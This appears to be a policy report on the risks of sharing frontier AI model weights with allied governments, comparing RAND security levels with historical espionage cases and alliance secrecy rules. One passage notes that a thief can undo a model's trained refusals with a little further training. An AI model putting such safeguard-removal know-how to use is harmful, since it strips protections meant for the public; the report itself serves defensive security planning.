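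The study lists 44 attack vectors and defines five insight security levels, each building on the matching protection for weights. Its 20 experts rated threats that work through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. RAND's experts had given amateurs no more than a 20 per cent chance of stealing weights with any method that works through people. One reason for the difference is that employees can reveal an insight unintentionally but would not hand over two terabytes of weights by accident.

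The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At the lower levels this is ordinary good practice. At the top two levels it can mean restricting researchers' travel and communications. Progress slows when researchers cannot compare notes, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more sharply here than it does for weights.

A stolen training method, unlike stolen weights, is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but it can improve every model they build afterwards. A leading rival state is the thief most likely to have all three.

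The danger for an alliance comes from the contacts involved in a transfer. A partner can learn some of the developer's methods from the weights themselves, and if it wants to adapt the model, it will have questions for the engineers who built it. If the two sides exchange staff, people on both will learn things that nobody can later delete. A developer could reduce this risk by sending installers who had no part in training the model, though they would be less help when something went wrong.

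### What the known thefts show

Hackers have breached large technology companies that now develop or host frontier models. RAND's examples include an intrusion at Google, reported in 2010, in which the attackers could alter source code, and a 2022 breach in which the hacking group Lapsus$ stole Microsoft source code. Thiergart described a 2024 case in which an engineer left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design. None of these cases involved a model's weights. The engineer's case fits the concern about know-how, since an insider took documents far smaller than a weights file.

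RAND listed no loss of a leading model other than the Meta and Mistral leaks, and it cited no confirmed theft of frontier weights by a foreign state.

The absence of a known theft is reasonable evidence against a careless leak but almost none against espionage. Someone who posts a stolen model online reveals the theft, while a state that wants to use the model quietly has a strong reason to keep the theft secret. As an invented example, suppose an observer believes there is an even chance that a state has stolen a frontier model, and that such a theft would become public one time in ten. If no theft is reported, the observer should lower that estimate only from 50 to 47 per cent. For a criminal group whose thefts become public nine times in ten, the estimate should fall from 50 to 9 per cent.

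The developer's record therefore cannot be the standard for judging a partner. A developer may have suffered a theft without knowing it, and a partner's copy would then give that thief nothing new.

### Could a partner's classified facility be stronger?

A defence ministry or intelligence agency starts with several advantages over a commercial laboratory. It can vet staff using official records that a company cannot legally see. It may already have the kind of buildings the SL5 draft describes, and its own spies may warn it of attacks.

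A ministry that only wants answers from a finished model has an easier job than the model's developer. The developer has to train models, let hundreds of researchers experiment and serve customers over the internet, and RAND thought the internet connection impossible to defend against the most capable attackers. The ministry can run the model on an isolated network for a limited group of vetted users. Nevo proposes that the American government start similarly, with small secure sites that run models but do not train them. In an emergency, developers could also move a model to these sites if it turned out to be dangerous.

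Governments' own record gives reason to doubt that they can keep the weights secure. RAND's list of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security includes several American intelligence agencies. RAND cites the loss of secrets from the National Security Agency and of hacking tools from the Central Intelligence Agency, both reported in 2017. Few allies spend as much on protecting secrets as those two agencies. Disconnecting a network makes theft harder but doesn't rule it out, since the list also includes Iran's nuclear programme, and gaining digital access to isolated networks is one of the 38 attack vectors.

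Vetting also has limits. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking information between 1985 and 2017. In almost 40 per cent of the cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This supports training staff to report what they see, but most cases had no such warning on record.

A top-secret rating does not amount to SL5 either, because protection equal to that for top-secret compartmented intelligence is only one of many requirements in RAND's benchmark. Rooms built for secret documents were not designed for a two-terabyte file in constant use by powerful chips. Thiergart and colleagues think the American rules for such rooms may need updating for AI data centres. Nevo says that no existing facility, public or private, can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states, and estimates that full-scale sites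 would cost tens of billions of dollars.

A partner's classified facility could therefore be more secure than a commercial laboratory if it is small and isolated, runs the model without training it, and admits only vetted staff. This is realistic if the laboratory is between SL2 and SL3, where Thiergart placed most developers in 2025. It does not apply to the partner's ordinary office networks or to a facility that no outsider has tested. RAND's examples of government breaches are mostly American, so they do not establish how a particular ally would compare. To find out, the originating state would have to inspect the building and try to break in, as Nevo recommends that American agencies do every quarter for important domestic AI systems.

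The comparison will also change over time. If developers reach SL5 by 2029, a partner's facility that was the safest place for the weights in 2026 could become the easiest place to steal them from, even if its own security had not declined. A partner that wants to keep receiving new models would have to improve its security as fast as the developer does.

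## What have spies taken from alliances, and from which members?

Allies have shared frontier models too rarely and too recently for anyone to judge how often partners lose them. But they have shared other secrets since the Second World War, including designs for bombs and uranium centrifuges, intelligence reports and aircraft data, and spies have stolen some of each. If the least secure member sets the security of all, most of these losses should have come from the members with the worst protection.

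### Eight losses compared

In the table, Urenco is the uranium-enrichment company that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up in 1971. The Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

| Case | Who held the secret | How it got out | When the loss came to light | Effect on sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | A British scientist on the wartime atomic bomb project | He gave written data to Soviet couriers | 1949, about seven years after he volunteered to spy | Atomic talks stopped for a time, but the alliance held |
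| David Greenglass | An American army sergeant on the same project | He gave sketches and notes to a Soviet courier | 1950, at least four years later | It blunted American criticism of Britain |
| Soviet ring in Australia | Officials and office staff | They passed papers and information to the Soviet embassy | 1947, from Soviet messages over a year old | American cut-off in 1948, full ties again in 1953 |
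| A. Q. Khan | A Dutch subcontractor working for Urenco | He translated secret papers and took some home | Suspicion in 1975, full gravity in 1979 | British protests, but Urenco carried on |
| Herman Simm | The head of security at Estonia's defence ministry | He gave Russia over 2,000 pages | 2008, about 13 years after he began | Estonia lost credibility in NATO |
| Jeffrey Delisle | A Canadian naval intelligence centre | He copied files to a USB key | By 2012, when he pleaded guilty | Canada feared losing some allied intelligence |
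| Japan's defence networks | The defence ministry | Chinese military hackers broke in | 2020 | American officials warned that sharing could suffer |
| F-35 contractor | An Australian firm with 50 staff | A hacker used out-of-date software | November 2016, after about four months | Officials stressed that the data was unclassified |

In at least four of these cases, one member leaked a secret that had come from another. Australians passed on British papers, a Dutch firm exposed a German centrifuge, Estonia lost NATO documents, and the hacked contractor held data covered by American export rules. Much of the harm therefore fell on governments that had no control over the office that leaked. A developer that gave its weights to a partner would be in the same position.

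### States with weak protection

Australia in the 1940s fits the weakest-link claim best. American and British codebreakers decrypted a small number of Soviet intelligence telegrams in a programme later known as Venona. Horner writes in *The ‘fourth arm’ of Australia’s defence* that these telegrams pointed to about a dozen Australians who had given the Soviet embassy information. One was a typist in the attorney-general's office, whose information reached the embassy through a member of the Communist Party. According to the magazine Overland, the same party member gave Moscow two top-secret papers that planners had written for the British War Cabinet.

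Australia had no service that could catch such a spy ring. Horner, the official historian of Australia's security service, describes the existing investigators as ineffective and without the skills for the job. But better security in Canberra would not have kept British secrets safe, because Moscow also had sources in Britain. The British officials Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean defected within a few years (History of Government blog, *What’s the Context?*, 2020).

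A new member can bring an existing spy into an alliance, as Estonia did when it joined NATO in 2004. An Estonian court found that Herman Simm had passed NATO and other diplomatic material to Russia's foreign intelligence service between 1995 and 2008, the Associated Press (2019) reported. His spying therefore began nine years before Estonia joined. NATO's classified damage analysis ranked Simm among the "most damaging" spies in the alliance's history, according to History News Network's *New Documents Reveal Truth on NATO's 'Most Damaging' Spy*.

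Simm ran the defence ministry's security department until 2006, according to *The damage done by Simm is now said to be considerable* in Maclean's. An inspector who asked that department whether NATO's papers were safe would have been relying on the word of the spy who ran it. An originating state could make the same mistake if it checks a partner's buildings and rules but leaves the partner to vet its own security staff.

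Japan, a large and wealthy ally, had a similar problem with its networks. In 2020 the US National Security Agency (NSA) found Chinese military hackers inside Japan's classified defence systems. The hackers had deep and persistent access and were after plans, capabilities and assessments of military weaknesses, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Schneier on Security's *China Hacked Japan’s Military Networks* (2023). The head of the NSA and a deputy national security adviser flew to Tokyo to brief the defence minister.

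The Post relied on unnamed current and former officials, and the information they described was mainly Japanese. The case is therefore better evidence of a weak network than of lost American secrets. It also shows a limit to helping a partner by sending experts, because a government may not want foreign experts inside its most secret systems even when it needs them. Japan turned down a US offer of a team to assess the damage and remove the intruders, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Chinese hackers reportedly breached Japan’s classified defense systems*.

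### Contractors and their suppliers

Two of the worst-protected holders in the table were companies, both several steps away from the governments that owned the secrets. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, joined the Dutch engineering firm FDO in May 1972, according to an extract from David Albright's book published by Simon & Schuster. FDO's owner was a contractor for Urenco's Dutch partner company. Urenco's gas centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to separate its isotopes, and can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs.

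The rules should have kept Khan away from the designs. The United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had had an understanding on centrifuge secrecy since 1960, according to Burr's *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology*. The treaty behind Urenco also required all three member countries to approve any outsider's access. *Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair, gives two explanations for the failure. In one, Khan received secret papers through a misunderstanding, although he was cleared only for the lower grade of "restricted". In the other, the Dutch had cleared him for secret material, but a security officer failed to tell the three countries' joint commission.

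Khan spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge, and the firm let him take documents home, where his wife helped translate them. Staff saw him in the production area with a writing pad, and he asked colleagues to photograph drawings for him. The Dutch took him off centrifuge work in 1975, but he kept asking Urenco staff and contractors for information after returning to Pakistan.

Investigators disagreed about how much they could prove. The Dutch government's published report found no conclusive proof that Khan had deliberately taken or passed on secrets, though it considered it plausible that Pakistan had gained through him, according to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*. Findings from 1979 that the government kept secret went further, concluding that he had been in a position to gather all of FDO's centrifuge knowledge (Kernenergie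 in Nederland, 2005). The secret findings are stronger evidence that Khan could have stolen the knowledge than that he did. But he later confessed to selling nuclear secrets to Libya, North Korea and Iran, and Burr treats the theft as settled.

The Australian contractor was four levels down from the main defence contracts, according to First 5000's *Adelaide defence firm hacked for F35 data*. The National Law Review reported that the attacker exploited software the firm had not updated for a year, and could also have logged in with "admin" as both username and password. iTnews quoted an official of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security and eavesdropping agency, as saying the attacker had "full, unfettered access". Such a firm would fail even RAND's SL1, which includes multifactor authentication.

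The attacker took about 30 gigabytes of data on the F-35 fighter, the P-8 patrol aircraft and other projects, as *F-35 stealth fighter data stolen in Australia defence hack* (2017) reported. The data included a diagram of a new navy ship detailed enough to zoom in on the captain's chair, according to Zeus News' *Secret F-35, P-8, C-130 data stolen in Australian defence contractor hack*. The government said the data was commercially sensitive but not classified, so the loss was probably much less serious than Khan's.

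Neither case means that the Netherlands or Australia protected its secrets badly everywhere. A partner could likewise keep the weights in a highly secure government facility but give a copy to a company for fine-tuning or backup. The company would then be a holder too, and the originating state might not know its name.

### Insiders with permission

Six of the eight losses came from people whose work gave them access. Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis, joined the American part of the bomb project as a member of a British team. Britain certified him as trustworthy. The US Army's Manhattan Engineer District, which ran the project, accepted this without further inquiry because Britain was a sovereign state, according to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study for the US Congress by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

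The British had known since 1941 that German secret police reports named Fuchs as a Communist, but they could not verify the claim. Fuchs offered his services to the Russians in 1942, according to The National Archives' *ID card for Klaus Fuchs* (1950). He had full access to research in New York on separating uranium, and worked at the Los Alamos laboratory from August 1944 until June 1946.

Britain looks like the weak link here, and the other two scientists in the committee's study, whom Britain had also vouched for, strengthen that impression. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, gave a Soviet officer samples of uranium. Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born British physicist, fled to the Soviet Union in 1950. The committee could not prove that he had spied before leaving, but assumed that the Soviets now had everything he knew.

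But American vetting also failed. Greenglass, an American machinist, had joined the Young Communist League at 16, and the army still sent him to Los Alamos. The committee explained that wartime security officers had spent much of their effort looking for German, Italian and Japanese agents, while the Soviet Union was an ally. Fuchs also took many of his secrets from laboratories that Americans guarded. He got in because the Americans relied on a British promise, so better physical security in either country would not have stopped him.

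The committee concluded that vetting people matters most, and that physical barriers and document control come second. Good conduct at work was a poor guide to loyalty, because Fuchs and Pontecorvo both had reputations for following security rules scrupulously. An alliance that shares weights and accepts each partner's clearances would repeat the arrangement that let Fuchs into Los Alamos, unless it also limited what a cleared person could do alone.

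The case of Delisle, a junior naval officer, shows how little skill such a theft can take. Prosecutors told the court that he searched his work computer for references to Russia, copied what he found to a USB key and took it away, according to the Associated Press (2013). His centre had access to information from all five countries in the Five Eyes. The court fined him C$111,817, the amount Russia had paid him, according to the Public Prosecution Service of Canada's *Sentence in R. v. Delisle* (2013).

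### Who finds the leak

American intelligence found the evidence that exposed Fuchs, the Australian ring and the hackers in Japan. In all three cases, a partner learned of the spies or intruders from the United States. A partner's good-faith assurance that its copy of the weights is safe may therefore be weak evidence that it is.

A partner that does suspect a loss may not report it promptly. In 1980 the British MP Tam Dalyell asked why the Dutch had told Britain about the breach at Urenco four years late. The prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, replied that a Dutch report had examined how far officials understood the significance of Khan's activities, but was confidential (Hansard, 1980). The delay may have come from misjudgement rather than concealment. Khan could still travel to the Netherlands after he left FDO, because nobody understood how serious the case was until 1979.

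A state that knows about a leak may be unable to prove it without exposing its own source. In February 1948 the head of MI5, Britain's security service, flew to Australia to warn the prime minister, Ben Chifley, but could not mention the decrypted telegrams. According to a declassified U.S. Department of Defense history of American codebreaking, he instead offered a weak story about a possible mole, which did not persuade Chifley. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, told him the real source in July, and Chifley agreed to a new security service in September.

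Prosecutors had a similar problem with Fuchs. The investigation found no evidence of espionage, and the conviction rested solely on his confession, according to The National Archives. If a state that shared model weights learned from its own spies that a rival had obtained a partner's copy, it could likewise have to choose between protecting its source and convincing the partner.

### What happened to sharing afterwards

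Of the eight losses, only the Australian one led to a broad cut-off. The United States stopped sending Australia classified information in mid-1948, on 20 May according to Labour History Canberra's *Venona and the banning of the Communist Party of Australia* (2015). Chifley appealed to the Americans one last time, but they refused, and he then set up the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation, which began work in March 1949.

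The pressure therefore produced the reform that warnings alone had not, but reform did not restore intelligence sharing. The Americans allowed a limited exchange only after Robert Menzies, a conservative, won the election of December 1949, and they restored full ties in 1953. They were judging the Australian government as well as its security procedures, so a partner could not be sure that fixing its procedures would be enough.

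The cut-off also hurt the countries that had not leaked. It damaged early American eavesdropping on China and caused a serious rift with Britain, according to the U.S. Department of Defense history. Attlee complained to President Truman that American and British knowledge was so mixed that keeping American secrets from Australia would mean withholding most British reports as well, and that Britain would have to break with one ally or the other over defence.

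Weights are easier to withhold because each new model is a separate set of files. But Attlee's difficulty would return if one partner fine-tuned a model and passed the result to another, or if several partners built a joint system around the model. The originating state could then punish one partner only by disrupting the others.

Fuchs's arrest harmed sharing less than its notoriety suggests. Britain, the United States and Canada suspended their atomic talks, but the wider relationship remained solid, according to the History of Government blog. Atomic sharing was already narrow. Britain and the United States had agreed in 1948 to exchange information in nine areas. A memorandum by Arneson, a State Department official, in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, blamed the restrictions on the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress passed years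 before the arrest.

Arneson also reports that when Britain decided after the war to build large reactors for plutonium, American negotiators questioned whether to help, because the country would be so exposed in a future war. A partner's location can make it a risky place to keep model weights, even if its staff are loyal and its networks are secure.

Allies responded more mildly in the other cases. Thatcher told Parliament that Britain had made its concern about Khan "very clear to our partners" (Hansard, 1979), and the three countries' joint committee discussed the breach, but Urenco survived. The Moscow Times reported that a Canadian intelligence official told the court Delisle's crimes had put Canada at risk of being "cut off of certain intelligence". According to Arab News, American officials warned that the remaining gaps in Japan's networks could impede greater sharing.

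*Estonia, NATO Weigh Damage Done By Russian Mole* (Lobjakas, 2009) counted lost reputation and credibility among the costs of the Simm case, and Estonia remained in the alliance. Embarrassment is a penalty, but it did not prevent these losses. A threat to withhold the next model would be stronger if the originating state could carry it out without hurting itself, which it could not do with Australia.

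### Why the known cases mislead

Seven of the eight cases in the table involve a partner or a partner's contractor, but only because the table focuses on secrets that allies held for one another. It is therefore not evidence that partners leak more often than the United States. RAND's list of breaches includes American intelligence agencies, so the United States, the strongest member, has also lost secrets it guards most closely.

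Undiscovered cases are a bigger problem, because any ranking of members by known leaks can change when someone opens an archive or decrypts an old message. In 1951 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy reported that, as far as anyone knew, no spy had stolen atomic secrets from the United States since mid-1946, while the British programme had suffered further breaches. Britain therefore looked like much the weaker partner. But over the next few years investigators identified more atomic spies in America, and it took many years for the full scale of Soviet espionage to emerge, according to the History of Government blog.

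The number of spies found in a country also depends on how well it looks for them. The Estonian Security Police, which exposed Simm, presented the case in its *Annual Review 2008* as proof of its officers' quality. The agency had an obvious interest in saying so, but a partner with one exposed spy may indeed be safer than one whose security service has never caught anyone.

Size distorts the comparison in the other direction. Suppose a large country has 100,000 people with access to secrets, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a spy in a given year. A small partner has 1,000 such people but vets them far less well, so each is five times as likely to spy. The large country can still expect one new spy a year, and the small one only one every 20 years.

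The risk of an insider stealing a weights file depends less on how many people hold clearances than on how many can access the file. If 500 people at the developer have access, and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of stealing the file in a given year, the developer's yearly risk is about 10 per cent. A partner that gives access to only 20 people has a yearly risk of about 2 per cent, even if each of them is five times as likely to steal it. Limiting access can therefore make up for weaker vetting, though it does nothing about hackers or a spy who runs the security department.

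### Where weights differ from older secrets

Most of the spies in these cases took secrets piece by piece. Simm took 2,000 pages over 13 years, and Delisle had to search for material worth selling. Each document had some value on its own, and each arrest stopped further losses. Part of a weights file is worth little, because every answer depends on calculations in all the model's layers, but once a thief has the whole file, the loss is complete.

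Dividing the secret among many people partly protected the atomic project. About 200,000 people worked on it in the three countries, but only a few hundred could have given the Soviet Union wide-ranging information. A developer can divide its research in the same way, but a machine that answers questions with the model must have access to all of the weights, so every holder that runs the model has the complete secret in one place.

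A spy's scientific knowledge also matters less for stealing model weights than it did for stealing atomic secrets. Greenglass had no scientific training and could not supply a formula when a Soviet officer asked for one. His courier later suggested visiting him again, but the courier's superior thought it was not worth the trouble. Fuchs was far more valuable because he understood what he was passing on. A technician can copy a weights file without understanding any of it, so the people who maintain a partner's machines may be as dangerous as its best scientists.

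Model weights are harder to steal than secrets that a physicist could memorise or Khan could copy onto a writing pad, because the file is so large. A two-terabyte model is about 67 times as large as the data that the hacker took from the Australian contractor. But Delisle's method would still work on a machine that let users copy files to a portable drive.

Countries that obtained stolen bomb or centrifuge designs also still had years of industrial work to do. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that Fuchs, Pontecorvo, Nunn May and Greenglass together advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. Pakistan had to buy equipment abroad for its centrifuges, including 6,200 steel tubes. In this respect, Fuchs and Khan resemble someone who steals a developer's training methods more than someone who steals a finished model.

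Their secrets also stayed useful for much longer. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, centrifuges that investigators found in Iran and Libya in the early 2000s used technology from Khan's time at FDO. Open-weight models, by contrast, have recently caught up with the best closed ones within months. A single leak of weights may therefore do less lasting damage than Khan did, though a spy who stayed in place as long as Simm and copied each new model might do as much.

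The atomic partners also gained from working together. American scientists almost unanimously believed the project would have taken significantly longer without their British and Canadian colleagues, so excluding Britain would have kept Fuchs out but delayed the bomb. A partner that only runs a finished AI model does not help build it. Unless that partner offers something else, such as chips, data or intelligence, the state sharing the weights would take a similar risk for a smaller benefit.

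## How do intelligence alliances protect the secrets they share?

Many of these losses happened even though the allies had written rules for guarding each other's secrets. Several of the rulebooks are now public. They limit who may receive a secret and specify how well the recipient must guard it. Some of the rules would also work for model weights.

### Close and outer partners

The Five Eyes partnership grew out of the UKUSA agreement on communications intelligence, which is information from intercepted messages. Britain and the United States signed it on 5 March 1946, according to NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release*. NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955) contains a revised text that officials of the two countries informally agreed in 1956. Each side gave the other whatever it intercepted, decrypted or translated, without waiting for a request. Even these two closest partners guarded their methods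 a little more than their results. A country needed the other's consent to withhold any of this material, but to withhold a method it only had to describe what it was withholding.

The agreement defined anyone outside the United States and the Commonwealth as a "third party". Neither country could tell a third party that the agreement existed, or generally work with one on communications intelligence, without the other's consent. Each also needed the other's consent to pass the intelligence to anyone who would exploit it commercially. A similar rule for weights would stop a partner from giving its copy to a domestic AI company.

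The NSA now calls Canada, Australia and New Zealand Second Parties. Under the agreement, they were neither parties nor third parties. Britain worked with them only after they had fully accepted its regulations on handling signals intelligence, and only while they followed those regulations. Britain generally needed American consent to pass them American material. The NSA or its British counterpart, GCHQ, decided which technical material was relevant to the three countries' work.

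Britons, Australians and New Zealanders staffed Australia's centre in Melbourne, and GCHQ controlled its technical work, so a stronger partner could see from the inside how a weaker one handled secrets. A developer could do the same by posting staff at a partner's site, though some governments would probably object, as Japan did when it refused an American team after the Chinese intrusion.

### Release markings and originator control

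Documents carry markings that show who may see them. On American intelligence, NOFORN means that no foreigner may see it, and REL TO comes before a list of countries that may. ORCON, short for originator control, means that the agency that produced the information decides who else receives it, even after sharing it. Similarly, only the originator of a NATO document may change its secrecy level.

Between governments, originator control takes the form of the third-party rule. The rule appears in the 1961 General Security Agreement between the United States and Britain, quoted in Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018). A general security agreement is a standing promise about all the classified information that two governments exchange. Under the 1961 agreement, the recipient may not release information to a third government without approval or use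 it for any purpose other than the one given. The recipient must also protect the information to substantially the same degree as the sender does and respect any trade secrets in it. The duty to respect trade secrets would matter for weights, which are usually a company's most valuable trade secret.

The agreement also normally bars firms controlled by a third country from receiving classified contracts, although the government releasing the information can make an exception. A partner would need such an exception to run its copy of a model in a foreign-owned data centre.

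Governments have sometimes treated their own oversight bodies as third parties. Privacy International argues that this can cripple independent oversight, because a foreign agency is unlikely to consent to an inquiry. If allies shared a model, the third-party rule could prevent a partner country's parliament or AI safety institute from testing a system that the country's own ministries use. An agreement on sharing weights should therefore name the bodies that may examine the model.

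### How the United States chooses recipients

The National Disclosure Policy governs the release of classified American military information to foreign governments. DSCA, the Pentagon agency that manages arms sales, describes it as a set of criteria and limits administered by a committee drawn from several departments. According to a Defense Security Cooperation University training text, *Technology Transfer, Disclosure, Export Controls, and International Programs Security* (2024), the decision depends on whether access is in America's best interest and whether the recipient "can and will" protect the information. Even if both conditions are met, other security and foreign policy considerations may rule out access.

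The policy divides military information into eight categories and sets a ceiling for most countries in each. A government might be eligible for secret information in one category but only confidential information in another. For regular partners, the committee sets these ceilings only after the country has passed an on-site security survey and negotiated a general security agreement. Anything above the ceiling needs an exception. Approved information then travels through government-to-government channels under a Department of Defense directive, so a company following this model could not send its weights directly to an allied ministry.

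Intelligence agencies apply a similar test. Under guidance from ODNI, the office that oversees them, they should be confident that a recipient has the "capability and intent" to give information substantially the same protection as the United States does. Officials can base this judgement on the committee's surveys, counterintelligence assessments or advice from the American embassy.

Surveys become less useful as they age. GAO's *Defense Trade*, a 2003 review by Congress's auditors, charted the dates of the surveys and CIA risk assessments for countries that had recently received exceptions. Age would matter more for model weights, because a five-year-old survey could not cover a data centre built last year.

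The "substantially the same" test has a deeper weakness for weights because it compares the partner's security with the originator's, not with the attacker's capabilities. If the developer is between SL2 and SL3, a partner can pass the test while remaining vulnerable to most intelligence agencies. The test also ignores the risk that each additional holder adds, however well it protects its copy. An originating state would do better to require a fixed level, such as SL4, even if its own developer has not reached it yet.

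### NATO's common standards

NATO has 32 members, so it relies on a common minimum standard, which members may exceed. Each member has a national security authority that applies the standard at home, and the NATO Office of Security inspects members periodically. NATO's directive on information security covers copying, transmission, receipts, destruction, breaches and release to countries outside the alliance.

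Joint inspection can be easier to accept politically than a bilateral survey, because a government that would not let American experts into its networks might admit inspectors from an organisation it belongs to. But inspectors depend on local officials to show them what matters, and in Estonia the responsible official was a Russian spy. Inspectors checking the security of model weights should therefore test the machines directly, not just review a ministry's records.

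### Japan raises its standard

Partners can take a long time to meet an ally's expectations, as Japan did. In 2006–07 it emerged that a junior naval officer had copied details of Aegis, an American air-defence system for warships, onto a disc, and that other officers had then made their own copies. The United States paused shipments of parts for a Japanese destroyer's Aegis upgrade, according to Hughes and Ogi (2026), who trace Japan's reforms in the *RUSI Journal*.

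The United States and Japan signed a general security agreement in August 2007. Hughes and Ogi link American pressure for stricter vetting mainly to plans for closer military cooperation, so the leak may not have been decisive. The agreement called for "substantially equivalent" protection, which allowed Japan to use its own mix of laws, internal orders and contracts. A 2013 law set out a clear vetting procedure for the most sensitive secrets. Japanese companies have since assembled and maintained F-35 fighters, and Hughes and Ogi found no reported leak of classified F-35 information from Japan.

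Civilian technology remained a gap. The Japan Times (2023) reported that Japan feared exclusion from research projects and from closer ties with the Five Eyes. Sanae Takaichi, then the economic security minister, warned that companies could miss out on contracts with allies in fields such as advanced chips and cybersecurity, according to another report in The Japan Times (2023).

Parliament passed a clearance law for economic security information in May 2024. Under Japanese Law Translation's *Act on the Protection and the Utilization of Critical Economic Security Information* (2024), officials and contractors' staff need a clearance that lasts up to ten years. With the person's consent, investigators look into seven matters:

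- links to espionage or terrorism, including the nationality of close relatives
- criminal and disciplinary records
- past mishandling of information
- drug use
- mental disorders
- drinking
- finances

Ministers and several other senior politicians are exempt. Contractors also need suitable facilities, and Japan may send the information abroad only to governments and international bodies that protect it equally well. Leaking it carries up to five years in prison. The system began operating on 16 May 2025 and covers AI among other sectors, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Only Those Who Pass Evaluation*.

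Japan's 2024 law might not cover a frontier model's weights. It protects information at the confidential level, the lowest of Japan's three, whereas RAND's SL5 calls for the protection given to top-secret compartmented intelligence. The 2013 law covers the higher levels, but the Institute of Geoeconomics' *Remaining Challenges for Operationalizing Japan's Information Security Legislation* notes that its list of subjects does not directly mention advanced civilian technology. The 2013 law could probably cover weights that Japan received for defence, but weights that an American developer supplied directly to a Japanese company might come under neither law, because the 2024 system was designed for information the government holds.

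A Japanese clearance is not automatically valid abroad, and Japan's agreement with the United States covers only classified military information. Before Japan passed its clearance law, the Institute of Geoeconomics concluded that the country would have to amend or supplement that agreement to exchange other sensitive technology. The law made Japan a more credible partner but did not entitle it to any specific information or technology.

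The reforms also did not keep hackers out. The 2007 agreement and the 2013 law were in force when the NSA found Chinese hackers in Japan's defence networks in 2020. Vetting reduces the risk from staff but does little to protect a weak network. Japan has since worked on other weaknesses, and passed a cyber defence law in May 2025. As part of a push against foreign spies, the cabinet scheduled a National Intelligence Bureau to open on 31 July 2026, according to Japan Today's *Japan to launch new intelligence bureau on July 31* (2026).

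Six years passed between the security agreement and the 2013 law, and another 11 before the law on economic information. A frontier model can lose its lead in months. An ally therefore has to start improving its security before it is offered weights, and the originating state would have to say years in advance what it will require.

### Which rules would work for weights

| Rule | How it works for documents | What would change for weights |
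|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard | Cleared staff, approved rooms and networks | A required security level for every site with a copy |
| Inspection | A survey before release, then periodic visits | Inspectors also try to break in, and return before each new model |
| Incident reporting | The recipient reports a loss or unauthorised disclosure | The recipient also reports intrusions in which nothing seems to be missing |
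| Third-party consent | No release to another government without approval | The rule also covers altered copies and models trained on the answers |
| Compartments | Each reader receives only the relevant part | Staff can have separate roles, but the file must stay whole |
| Ceilings by subject | A country receives more in some fields than in others | The developer supplies a different model |

Minimum standards and inspections carry over to model weights with the least change. Incident reporting also carries over, but it would have to be much faster. A thief with a fast connection needs only hours to copy them, so a partner that waits until it is sure of a theft will usually report it too late. Partners should instead report suspected intrusions within hours. They will be reluctant to do this if every report means losing access to the next model, so the penalty should be much heavier for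 hiding an intrusion than for suffering one.

The third-party rule needs new definitions for model weights. A fine-tuned model consists largely of the original weights, so passing it on gives away nearly as much as passing on the original. A partner could also share a distilled model without releasing the original file. An agreement should cover both kinds of model but leave the partner free to share the model's ordinary answers, since a ministry that needed permission to share every translated paragraph would soon stop asking for it.

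The rule would be difficult to enforce because a copied file does not show which partner it came from. A developer could give each partner a slightly different version of the weights, so that a recovered copy could be traced to its source. This might deter a partner from sharing the weights openly, but it would not help against a thief who kept the copy hidden or retrained it enough to obscure the differences.

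#### Why compartments fail

Dividing secrets into compartments is among the best protections intelligence agencies have, because a spy with access to one compartment can take only what is in it. An appendix to an agreement between the United States and Canada, which the NSA has declassified, divided communications intelligence into three categories and allowed further divisions within the upper two.

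A model cannot be divided in this way, even if each fragment of text passes through only part of its weights, because different fragments use different parts. A partner can still divide the work of running and using the model. The technicians who maintain the machines don't need the encryption keys, and the analysts who ask questions don't need access to the storage. These divisions make theft harder, but a thief who gets past them can take the whole model.

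The nearest equivalent to partial release is to give the partner a different model. A developer could train a small model on a frontier model's outputs for one kind of task, such as translating and summarising intercepted messages. If the small model were stolen, the thief would gain a good translator but not the frontier model's skill at hacking. Fine-tuning the frontier model itself for translation would not give the same protection, because most of its other abilities would still be in the file.

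Another option is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. A thief can often undo a model's trained refusals with a little more training, but would have to teach the model the missing material. A capable state may have the data to do that, so this option works best against criminals and terrorists.

Substitutes fail when the partner wants the ability that makes the model dangerous. A cyber defence agency needs a model that can find weaknesses in software, and so does an attacker. A weaker model would be safer to share but might miss flaws that a rival's model finds.

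### Was sharing worth the leaks?

The Five Eyes, NATO and Urenco all survived serious leaks, perhaps because their members gained more from sharing than they lost to spies. The UKUSA papers show that officials had to make a similar comparison for some exceptions to the security rules in joint military commands, weighing "the advantages to be gained, as opposed to the risk involved".

An alliance's survival is only indirect evidence for this explanation. NATO's members also depend on each other for defence, so they had reasons to stay together whatever Simm had taken. An alliance can also be worthwhile even if sharing a particular secret was a mistake, so Urenco's survival does not show that it was sensible to let Khan's employer handle the centrifuge papers.

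Sharing is also harder to justify when a thief can copy the whole asset. Suppose an archive of documents is worth 100 units, and each year there is a 5 per cent chance that a spy steals 4 per cent of it from a partner before anyone notices. The expected loss is 0.2 units a year. If a model worth the same amount faces the same chance of theft, but the thief takes all of it, the expected loss is 5 units a year. Sharing the model would have to bring 25 times as much benefit to justify the risk.

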